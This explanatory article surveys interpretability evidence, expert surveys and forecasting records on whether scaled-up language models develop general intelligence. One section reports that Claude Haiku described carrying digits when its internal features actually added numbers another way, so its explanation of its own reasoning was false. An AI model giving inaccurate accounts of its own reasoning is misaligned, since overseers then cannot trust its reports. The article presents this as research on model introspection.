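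Some features served surprisingly different tasks. One feature that helped the model add 36 and 59 is active when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. It was also active when the model had to give the year of a journal's 36th volume, which was 1995 because the journal's numbering counted from 1959 (1959 + 36 = 1995). Replacing this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The model had apparently learned one piece of arithmetic and used it wherever it was needed, including in tables and astronomical records.

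Features also worked across languages. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, then replaced the features for "opposite" with ones for "synonym" found using English. The model gave a suitable synonym in each language. Translations of the same paragraph also shared more active features in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially when the languages had different alphabets. This fits the idea that larger models represent things more generally, but the comparison includes only two models.

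These are the clearest examples of general mechanisms in a commercial model, but each is much narrower than general intelligence. They are also selected successes, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, their graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

### Can a model report its own states?

Haiku's features added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a memorized table for the last digit. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. A model's explanation of its own reasoning can therefore be false even when its answer is right.

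Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether such reports are ever accurate. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a word such as "dust" and subtracted the average for other words, leaving a list of numbers v that represents the concept. The next step was to add it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation:

h → h + α·v

where α sets the strength of the injection. The prompt explained that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether the model detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named it correctly.

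Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it raised no false alarms. Injections did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" cannot explain the result. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, did best, but among the other models, success did not track capability closely.

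Small models may be different. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that injections made Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, favor "yes" just as much on unrelated questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that other open models did detect injections, with no false alarms in 80 trials. But the models often named the wrong concept, and "apple" was a common guess. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that a model might detect an irregularity without representing its own state.

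Studies of a single model at different stages of training help show where the ability to detect injections comes from. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3.1, a model with 32 billion weights. After pretraining, it raised many false alarms. After further training on example answers, it claimed to detect an injection 11.5 percentage points more often when there was none than when there was one. It first detected injections reliably enough to beat its false alarm rate after preference training, in which a model learns to favor the better of two answers. Its rate of correct reports was then 9.8 points higher than its rate of false alarms.

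Macar and colleagues traced the mechanism in another model, Gemma 3 27B. Features in earlier layers respond to the disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". The pretrained version lacks this circuit, so later training produced it without any change in model size. That training also hid much of what the circuit could do. When the researchers removed the finished model's learned tendency to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

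A related ability does develop during pretraining. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 which one they had altered. They compared its answers with those of a probe:

| Stage of pretraining | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1%, the same as guessing |
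| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe could easily read the information long before the model could report it. Even before training, when the weights were random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can succeed at this task by picking up an obvious trace, without any general ability to inspect its own computation. The result also depends on where the disturbance occurs. When they moved it from the first layer to the seventh, the fully trained model's score fell to 37.7%.

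### Good predictions without the underlying law

A model can predict something very well without learning the rule behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) devised a test of whether a model has learned the rule, based on how scientists use theories. Someone who knows Newton's laws can infer a great deal from a few observations, because the laws rule out most alternatives. The researchers therefore gave a trained network a few examples of a new task and examined how it generalized to the rest.

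In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. Vafa and colleagues created tasks by giving each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on a small number of labeled games. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position, and should tell different positions apart. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70 for giving the same answer and 0.62 for telling positions apart. A transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84.

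This is compatible with the earlier discovery of a board inside such a network, because a network can represent the board well enough to choose legal moves without relying on it for anything else. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the board, the networks often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the reproduced board frequently matched those on the real one.

Their best-known experiment used planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of orbits, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

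F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict this force, then used software to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all nonsensical. In three of them, the force did not depend on distance at all. The same search found the correct law when the researchers used a simpler model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

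*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

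What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100, its activations contained an almost perfect description of the ellipse, as in Kepler's account of planetary motion, while with only two they described the force almost perfectly, as in Newton's. Two positions are enough for Newton's law because the next position depends only on the current one and the one before.

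The network that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions, because its method handled noise better. Training for accurate prediction can therefore favor a less general solution. In a simpler experiment, larger token representations soon stopped improving the network's map of positions, while using fewer bins improved it a great deal. Liu and colleagues showed that a change in design can produce a representation that 20 billion tokens of training had not. But their networks were small and saw only simulated motion, and the evidence came from probes, so it does not show that the second network would apply Newton's law to a new task.

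### Comparing models of different sizes

Few researchers have followed a mechanism through a series of increasingly large models. Hanna and Ameisen did so for planning, in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They used a strict standard for planning, which required an internal representation of a future word to cause the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it.

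One test used the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which continues with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to represent "accountant" before writing it. The two smallest models always chose "a". The middle two did better, and the largest chose "an" more than 80% of the time.

The features for the planned word were already present in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. They were often inactive when those models made mistakes, and boosting them to five times their usual strength made "an" much more likely. So the mechanism developed over several model sizes rather than suddenly appearing in the largest.

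Planning over a whole line of poetry was much weaker. The largest Qwen model completed about 60% of couplets with a rhyme. Altering its rhyme features could change the last word of the line, but the earlier words did not fit the new rhyme any better. The Haiku model had passed a similar test, but it comes from a different developer and differs from the Qwen models in more than size.

Hanna and Ameisen also found that the models used different circuits for different kinds of planning, which they describe as "piecemeal planning abilities" with no unified mechanism. Their explanation resembles the quantization model, in which models learn the most useful skills first. They argue that planning is hard to learn and rarely needed to predict the next word, so a model learns it for one common task at a time. They suggest that reinforcement learning may put more pressure on a model to plan, because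 the model has to continue from its own earlier mistakes.

Differences between models' mechanisms are not always due to size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three known circuits, including induction heads, in six models with 160 million to 7 billion weights. Each circuit was concentrated in one or two heads in models whose attention heads share some of their computation, but spread over tens or hundreds in models with fully separate heads. A researcher who compared a small model of one kind with a large model of the other could easily mistake this difference for an effect of size.

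A model's mechanisms can also change, and its representations become more general, while its benchmark scores stay flat. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) follows features through the pretraining of a Pythia model with a billion weights. Early features detected particular pieces of words, such as the "ans" in "vans". Later ones detected abstract groups, such as nouns formed from verbs, and this development continued after the model's accuracy had leveled off. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) describes the effect of scale on the formation of such structures as under-explored.

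### Nobody knows what to look for

Researchers could test for a board, a force or a planned word because they knew what to look for, but nobody knows what general intelligence would look like in a model's weights. To train a probe for general intelligence, researchers would need examples of activations with and without it, which no one can supply.

Researchers could instead look for any large reorganization, whatever its purpose. Krakauer and colleagues cite unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on image-recognition networks, in which the statistical pattern of the weights changed mathematical form at the same point where the networks' error peaked. With such a measurement, researchers could detect a change without knowing what to look for, but they could not tell whether it had made the network more generally intelligent.

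General intelligence might not be a compact mechanism. Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic's remark that an accurate description of a model may need "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". If a general ability depended on millions of interacting features, researchers could map many of them correctly and still not recognize what they did together.

The tools also miss important parts of the computation. Anthropic's method explains how features affect one another but takes the model's attention patterns as given. In the French version of the test with opposites, a crucial step was missing from the graph, apparently because it worked by changing where the model directed its attention. Barez and colleagues list other problems, including features that change when researchers retrain the tool with a different random seed. They warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers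 understand about them may widen as models grow.

Outsiders cannot look inside the strongest models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release their weights, so only OpenAI could look for a general mechanism in Astra. ARC Prize could read the symbolic notes that Astra wrote during its games, but written reasoning cannot replace examining the activations, as Haiku's false account of its own arithmetic shows. Hanna and Ameisen described their work as the largest study of its kind on open models, and the biggest model they traced had 14 billion weights.

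## What experts believe and why

Researchers have neither found nor ruled out a general mechanism inside a large model. Experts who disagree about AGI are mostly interpreting indirect evidence, and their conclusions depend on what they mean by intelligence and what they think it requires.

### The AAAI survey

In a widely quoted survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (AAAI, 2025). The society sent the questionnaire to its whole community, and 475 people responded. Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, about a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America. The survey accompanied a review of the field that 24 experienced researchers carried out for the society between summer 2024 and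 spring 2025.

The 76% is probably a share of only some of the 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other AI with a physical body. If the share who chose AGI was between those two, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people.

It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) distinguishes three camps. The first thinks today's designs may need only more computation, more data and better training. The second keeps the same kind of network but adds reinforcement learning (RL) and long written reasoning. The third wants to replace the network with one that learns to simulate its surroundings. A respondent in the second camp could have called scaling "unlikely" to work if they took it to mean larger pretraining runs,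 or "likely" if they included RL because it was already in use.

Suppose AGI arrives in 2030 in a transformer that developers pretrained on text, trained with a hundred times as much RL as they use today, and modified so that its weights keep changing during use. People who had given opposite answers could all claim they were right. The phrase also sets no date, so someone who expected a new method to produce AGI within five years could have answered "very unlikely" too.

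Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organize the AAAI study, gave a reason for the pessimism in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. He said the gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since the release of GPT-4. This fairly described OpenAI's pretraining at the time, but RL and longer reasoning were already raising scores. The respondents also answered before OpenAI released o3 and before AI systems proved famous conjectures in autumn 2026. Their answers are good evidence of what academic researchers believed in early 2025, but weak evidence of their current views.

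### Surveys since then

Later surveys have used different questions. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters. The panel's median date for AGI was 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the Prediction of AGI in 2027 Be Graded?"). The institute counted a system as AGI only if it outperformed the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Google DeepMind would count a system at the median human level as AGI, but such a system would fall far short of the institute's standard.

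Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panelists also expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected about nine months earlier. They answered before GPT-6 Astra came out and before most of the year's mathematical results.

The definition of artificial general intelligence can change experts' forecasts by decades, even within one survey. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues about two milestones. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labor was 2116. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that full automation also requires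 businesses to adopt the machines. They add that asking about the same milestone in different ways can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the median in a survey from the previous year.

In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. That suggests they take the technology's power seriously, but a researcher could want a slowdown without believing that scaling leads to AGI. None of these surveys shows whether the 76% has risen or fallen.

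### Why predicting text might be enough

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, calls language "AGI-complete". The phrase adapts a term from computer science, where a method for solving a "complete" problem would also solve every other problem in its class. Predicting the next word may require a system to do arithmetic, follow a legal argument or guess what a jealous character will do. A system that could predict any text as well as possible would therefore need nearly every mental ability that people use to write.

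The argument is convincing for a perfect predictor, but real models are imperfect and can improve their predictions in many ways that fall short of understanding. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly without learning Newton's law in a form it could use for other tasks. A language model might likewise get most of the benefit of general intelligence from many narrower methods.

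The AAAI report's chapter on physical AI argues that text also leaves out everyday knowledge that writers assume their readers share. Someone who writes that they carried soup upstairs does not explain that they kept the bowl level. The chapter adds that a system that only watches or reads tends to learn which things go together, whereas one that acts can test what causes what. But it does not treat a body as strictly necessary for learning causes. Reinforcement learning weakens the objection, since a model that runs its own code or plays a game sees the consequences of its actions, though only in settings where developers can give it many attempts.

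A second argument for emergence relies on past experience. OpenAI did not design GPT-3 to do arithmetic, yet it learned some, and Pachocki expects abilities that nobody can name yet to appear as pretraining loss falls further. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* observes that language models still seem to improve with scale. Past gains are a good reason to expect new abilities from the next model, but a weaker reason to expect a single general ability, because models that gained separate skills one after another would produce the same record.

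### Learning from less, and learning on the job

Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system would need to read far less, a point he repeated to Musser in September 2026. By a common estimate, a child hears around 100 million words by the age of 13, while DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 14,000 times as many. If intelligence is the ability to learn quickly, a model that needs so much text looks like a poor learner, even if it knows a great deal.

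Astra's quick play on ARC-AGI-3 complicates this, because it suggests that slow learning during pretraining can produce a system that learns some new things quickly. Perhaps it is fairer to compare pretraining with evolution and childhood together, since evolution has already shaped a baby's brain. But if Astra had trained on thousands of similar games, Bach's objection would still largely hold.

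Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, objects that today's models stop learning after training. That is still broadly true of their weights, though notes and summaries helped Astra a great deal within a single game. Over longer periods, notes may be a poor substitute for learning, because a model that never got better at its work could end up spending most of its time reading them.

Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* predicts that human-level AGI will require some changes to the current approach. It lists computation that adapts while the model is in use, searchable external memory, and reliable internal models of the world. But it describes these changes as evolutions of the current approach, and says the internal models might emerge by themselves. Goertzel and DeepMind therefore agree on much of what is missing, but disagree about whether adding it would create a new kind of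 system.

Goertzel's other objection, that models lack originality, has held up less well. If it means that they can only rearrange solutions they have read, their proofs and refutations of open conjectures in 2026 disprove it, at least for mathematics. The objection could still hold for posing problems, where originality may be harder than in solving them and which has been tested much less. Mathematicians had already stated the conjectures, and a computer could often check the proofs. In Epoch AI's test of AI research, where models also had to choose their own experiments, they fell well short of human researchers.

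### A different design

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, goes further than Bach or Goertzel. In early 2025, as Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that "just scaling up" language models would not produce human-level AI, according to Fortune (2025). By January 2026 he had left Meta to start a company, and he told an audience at Davos that language models would never achieve humanlike intelligence and that a completely different approach was needed, according to Fortune (2026). He proposes using a world model, a system that learns to predict how its surroundings will change and can simulate actions before taking them.

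The word "never" makes this claim difficult to test before someone builds AGI, but its premises are easier to check. LeCun has described all current AI as "System 1", the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking. That description fits a model that answers immediately, but no longer one that works on a proof for days. The Othello network's board and Claude's planned rhymes also suggest that prediction can produce some internal models, but they don't show how reliable those models are. The orbit network's failure supports LeCun's concern, although Liu and colleagues got a much better representation without replacing the transformer.

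François Chollet is another often-quoted critic of language models. In October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated his 2024 remark that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years. When he made the remark, language models did poorly on his puzzles. Astra's later success on ARC-AGI-3 counts against the view that language models cannot deal with unfamiliar problems. But Chollet's complaint was that another design would have got there sooner, and Astra's success doesn't rule that out.

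Francesca Rossi of IBM, who was president of AAAI at the time of its survey, also wanted researchers to combine different methods. IBM's *Beyond big models* reports her argument that the field should look beyond scale to how intelligence works. Many AAAI respondents agreed. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they apply explicit rules to explicit facts. The proofs of 2026 make that estimate look too high for mathematics, because neural networks found them. Still, many of those systems could write programs or use proof-checking software, which are symbolic tools, and it is hard to say how much of the reasoning these tools contribute.

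Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain as a guide to future AI, expects AGI to come from a more brain-like learning algorithm. If he is right, we may learn little from today's models about when AGI will arrive. Astral Codex Ten replies that a new design need not cause a long delay. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and the release of ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power. If someone invented a better design in 2030, a leading lab could quickly train a very large version of it.

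That reply is about timing. Its premise, accepted for the sake of argument, is that AGI would not emerge inside the present kind of model. Current models could even help invent their replacement. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, found them divided over whether AI systems could set off a cycle of self-improvement. If a language model designed a different system that became AGI, the companies' forecasts of when AGI would arrive might still be correct, even though LeCun was right about the design.

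### Is the question badly posed?

Some critics reject the question. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna object that "AGI" is too vague to be a scientific goal. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, treats AGI as a story that benefits AI companies, because the promise of its imminent arrival makes their plans appear inevitable and skews debates about the harm AI is doing now. Both criticisms fit the announcements Brockman and Huang made in September 2026.

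The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone. They think no particular level of ability would suddenly change the economy once a system reached it, because organizations need time to find uses for a technology and rearrange their work around it. If a panel declared a model to be AGI, hospitals and law firms would still have the same staff and rules the next day.

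The best reply is that researchers can still study the underlying question without using the term "AGI". There is no exact moment when a student becomes fluent in French, but we can still ask whether a particular student is fluent and whether the fluency came from school or from a year in Paris. Similarly, researchers can ask whether a larger model, trained with the same recipe, gains a mechanism that improves performance on many unrelated tasks. They could also replace the term with the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which specifies a share of work, a level of performance and a price.

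Bender and Hanna's criticism is therefore strongest against announcements and loosely worded surveys. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is about what happens after a system gains an ability, so it could be correct even if the ability appeared suddenly in the weights. The main counterexample from Narayanan and Kapoor's critics is AI research. If AI systems could do all of it, progress might speed up inside a few companies even if the rest of the economy adopted AI slowly. Whether that would happen is a factual question that a better definition of AGI would not settle.

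### Facts, definitions and money

Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement among experts. People with similar training who work in the same organizations and have the same data often reach very different conclusions. Language models drafted most of the report, and Sarma and colleagues then checked it.

In a November 2026 debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil how likely it was that an explosion in AI progress would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and Erdil put it at about 20%. They were discussing the same event, so they disagreed about facts, though neither considered the gap huge. Erdil's median date for full automation, a separate and more demanding milestone, was 2040.

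The *State of AI Report* predicts AGI in 2027, while the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast is 2050. Much of this 23-year gap could come from different definitions of AGI. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report* doesn't define the term. Without a definition, nobody can tell how much of the gap reflects different expectations about the technology.

People can also agree about the direction of progress but disagree about its speed. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates direction from speed in the case for imminent superintelligence. A skeptic might accept that AI will do a growing share of AI research but doubt that it will do most of it within a few years. Evidence that models keep improving supports the claim about direction but may not help settle the dispute about speed.

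Some experts have a financial reason to favor one view. Fortune noted in 2025 that predictions of AGI from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic helped justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing and energy. Russell thought the companies had invested too much to admit a mistake. Several skeptics have interests too. LeCun's company is developing an alternative to language models, Chollet co-founded a lab pursuing a different route to AGI, and Goertzel has spent years building a rival system. Academic researchers in symbolic reasoning or robotics have careers that depend on those methods remaining relevant.

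Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which sells one of the leading families of models, yet he said at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, according to Fortune. His statement deserves some extra weight because it makes his own product sound less impressive. However, his company is also researching world models and would benefit if they turned out to be necessary for AGI. He was speaking eight months before Astra's release.

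## Past forecasts and the limits of forecasting

A forecaster's motives matter less when the forecast includes a number and a date, because anyone can check it later. The target dates of many AI forecasts made between 2022 and 2025 have now passed, and most of those forecasts were too cautious.

### The record so far

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A forecaster who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done fairly well.

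Todd's own forecasts were also too low, though they were higher than most people's. In August 2025, Todd expected the best score on FrontierMath to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year before that.

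Todd gives two main reasons for the errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often guessed a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how quickly low scores rise. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, the same amount of progress may later take it from 10% to 20%, not 12%.

AI systems began solving famous open problems in mathematics in autumn 2026, much earlier than almost everyone had forecast. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve one of these problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

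Forecasters underestimated AI most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. But most correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd's forecast of AI companies' revenue may turn out too high.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and some of Todd's early numbers were informal. A tournament that began in 2022 gives a more systematic record. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 169 superforecasters and experts who made forecasts on 172 questions. The outcomes of 38 are now known. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened in AI.

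| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on the MMLU exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

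Forecasters did much better when they followed AI closely and looked only a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated the score on a programming test (forecast 88%, actual 80.9%) and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test (forecast 62%, actual 82%). Even this group expected only about half the revenue that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were earning by the end of the year.

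A forecast can also go out of date before the survey closes. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.

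### One forecaster's changes of mind

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over programming and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. His many dated forecasts show how he responded to new evidence.

According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI when the scenario came out, but his median had moved from 2027 to 2028 that February. The most likely year and the median can be several years apart. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10% and 2030 8%, and spreads the rest thinly over later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2030. In January 2026 several newspapers compared the old most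 likely year with newer medians, which exaggerated how much he had changed his mind.

The project defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also forecasts two earlier milestones. The first, an Automated Coder, exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The second, a Superhuman AI Researcher, exists when such a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

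| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast | Reason or occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028, after 2027 for over two years | Models that pass tests still have gaps to cross before they can do real work; pretraining had slowed |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | A discussion with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | AGI | About 2030 | Progress was slower than in *AI 2027* |
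| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | The project had just released a new forecasting model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028, before that late 2029 | METR's time horizons were growing faster; Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him |
| April 2026 | AGI | About a year and a half sooner than in January | The same |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | Three methods of extrapolation gave similar dates |
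| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027; in August, a 50% chance before 2029 | METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic |
| November 2026 | AGI | Before 2028, with a chance of 35–65% across the project's forecasters | The same |

Kokotajlo delayed his forecast date for AGI by almost three years during 2025, then reversed most of that change in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gives two reasons for the reversal. METR's newer results led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would have to complete with 80% success, from three years of a person's work to one.

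In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) similarly estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. They later raised this to about 75%. The scenario also contained errors that a single measure of speed doesn't capture. Contrary to the scenario, China had not merged its AI projects by mid-2026, and the largest AI company was earning well over the predicted amount.

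In August the project also changed what it was forecasting. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives dates on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier forecasts had left it unclear whether they allowed for a government slowing it down. The three forecasters used the same computer model but gave different median dates for an Automated Coder: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

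Three months later, METR surprised all of them by reporting that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November.

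Kokotajlo deserves credit for publishing forecasts that others can check and for revising them openly. But he moved his dates by years after a few months of new data, so none of them was a firm prediction. Nearly all the evidence that led him to change them was about programming, revenue or the speed of AI research. That evidence helps predict when AI will be able to do certain jobs, but it is much less useful for judging whether scaling produces a general ability in a model's weights.

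### Why skill with scores doesn't carry over

Accurate short-term forecasters disagree about the distant future, so they have no shared view that would deserve extra weight. Among participants in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy so far and views on long-term risks. Epoch AI similarly found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as good at predicting benchmark scores for 2025 as people who expected them later.

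Forecasters who expect the same AI capabilities can give different probabilities of AGI because they define it differently. For example, two imaginary forecasters, Ana and Bo, agree about every benchmark score for 2027, including that the best model will score 99% on FrontierMath and have a time horizon of 200 hours. Both see a 70% chance that a system will match the median person on most cognitive tasks by the end of that year, and a 10% chance that one will outperform a top-tenth professional in every desk job at a reasonable cost. Asked for the chance of AGI by the end of 2027, Bo says 70%, using Google DeepMind's definition, while Ana says 10%, using one like the Forecasting Research Institute's.

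If every score comes out exactly as both forecasters predicted, the scores give no reason to prefer one forecaster's answer to the other's. Their answers differ only because they define AGI differently.

A third forecaster, Cy, accepts the same scores and Bo's definition but still says 10%, because he thinks benchmarks leave out most of what makes ordinary work hard. Ana and Cy give the journalist the same number, but only Cy disagrees with Bo about the facts. Epoch reports a real disagreement like Cy and Bo's between Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil. A crucial difference is how much each thinks benchmark progress reveals about progress toward AGI.

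None of the three has yet said whether the ability would be in the weights. If Bo thinks there is a 50% chance that a system meeting the definition would get its generality mainly from its weights, Bo's 70% becomes 35% for the narrower claim.

**No event would settle the question.** A forecasting tournament needs a rule for deciding who was right, and for AGI, organizers have had to use people's opinions. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. On the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, AGI will count as having arrived when more than half the members agree that it has. Panelists therefore have to predict each other's judgment as well as the technology. Such questions are easy to misread, and the institute revised its first report on the panel after readers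 found an error involving one of them, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

The panel's median date of 2050 also applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median probability for that was 80%, so they gave AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and an even chance only by the late 2050s.

Company forecasts are also hard to judge. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects this prediction to be proved clearly wrong by mid-2027, but notes that it is unclear how likely Anthropic considers it, since Anthropic's "we expect" might mean any probability above 50%.

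**There are no past cases to count.** Someone forecasting whether a government will fall can look up how often similar governments fell. Nobody has seen a general ability emerge in a large model, so there is no such frequency for AGI. One can try a rule that statisticians use for events that have never happened, which gives the next attempt a chance of

1/(n + 2)

after n failures. If each year since the field began in 1956 counts as an attempt, there have been about 70 failures, and the chance for next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. If each generation of GPT counts as one, and all six have failed, the chance for the next generation is 1/8, or 12.5%. The answer depends almost entirely on what counts as an attempt, and the past does not show which count is right.

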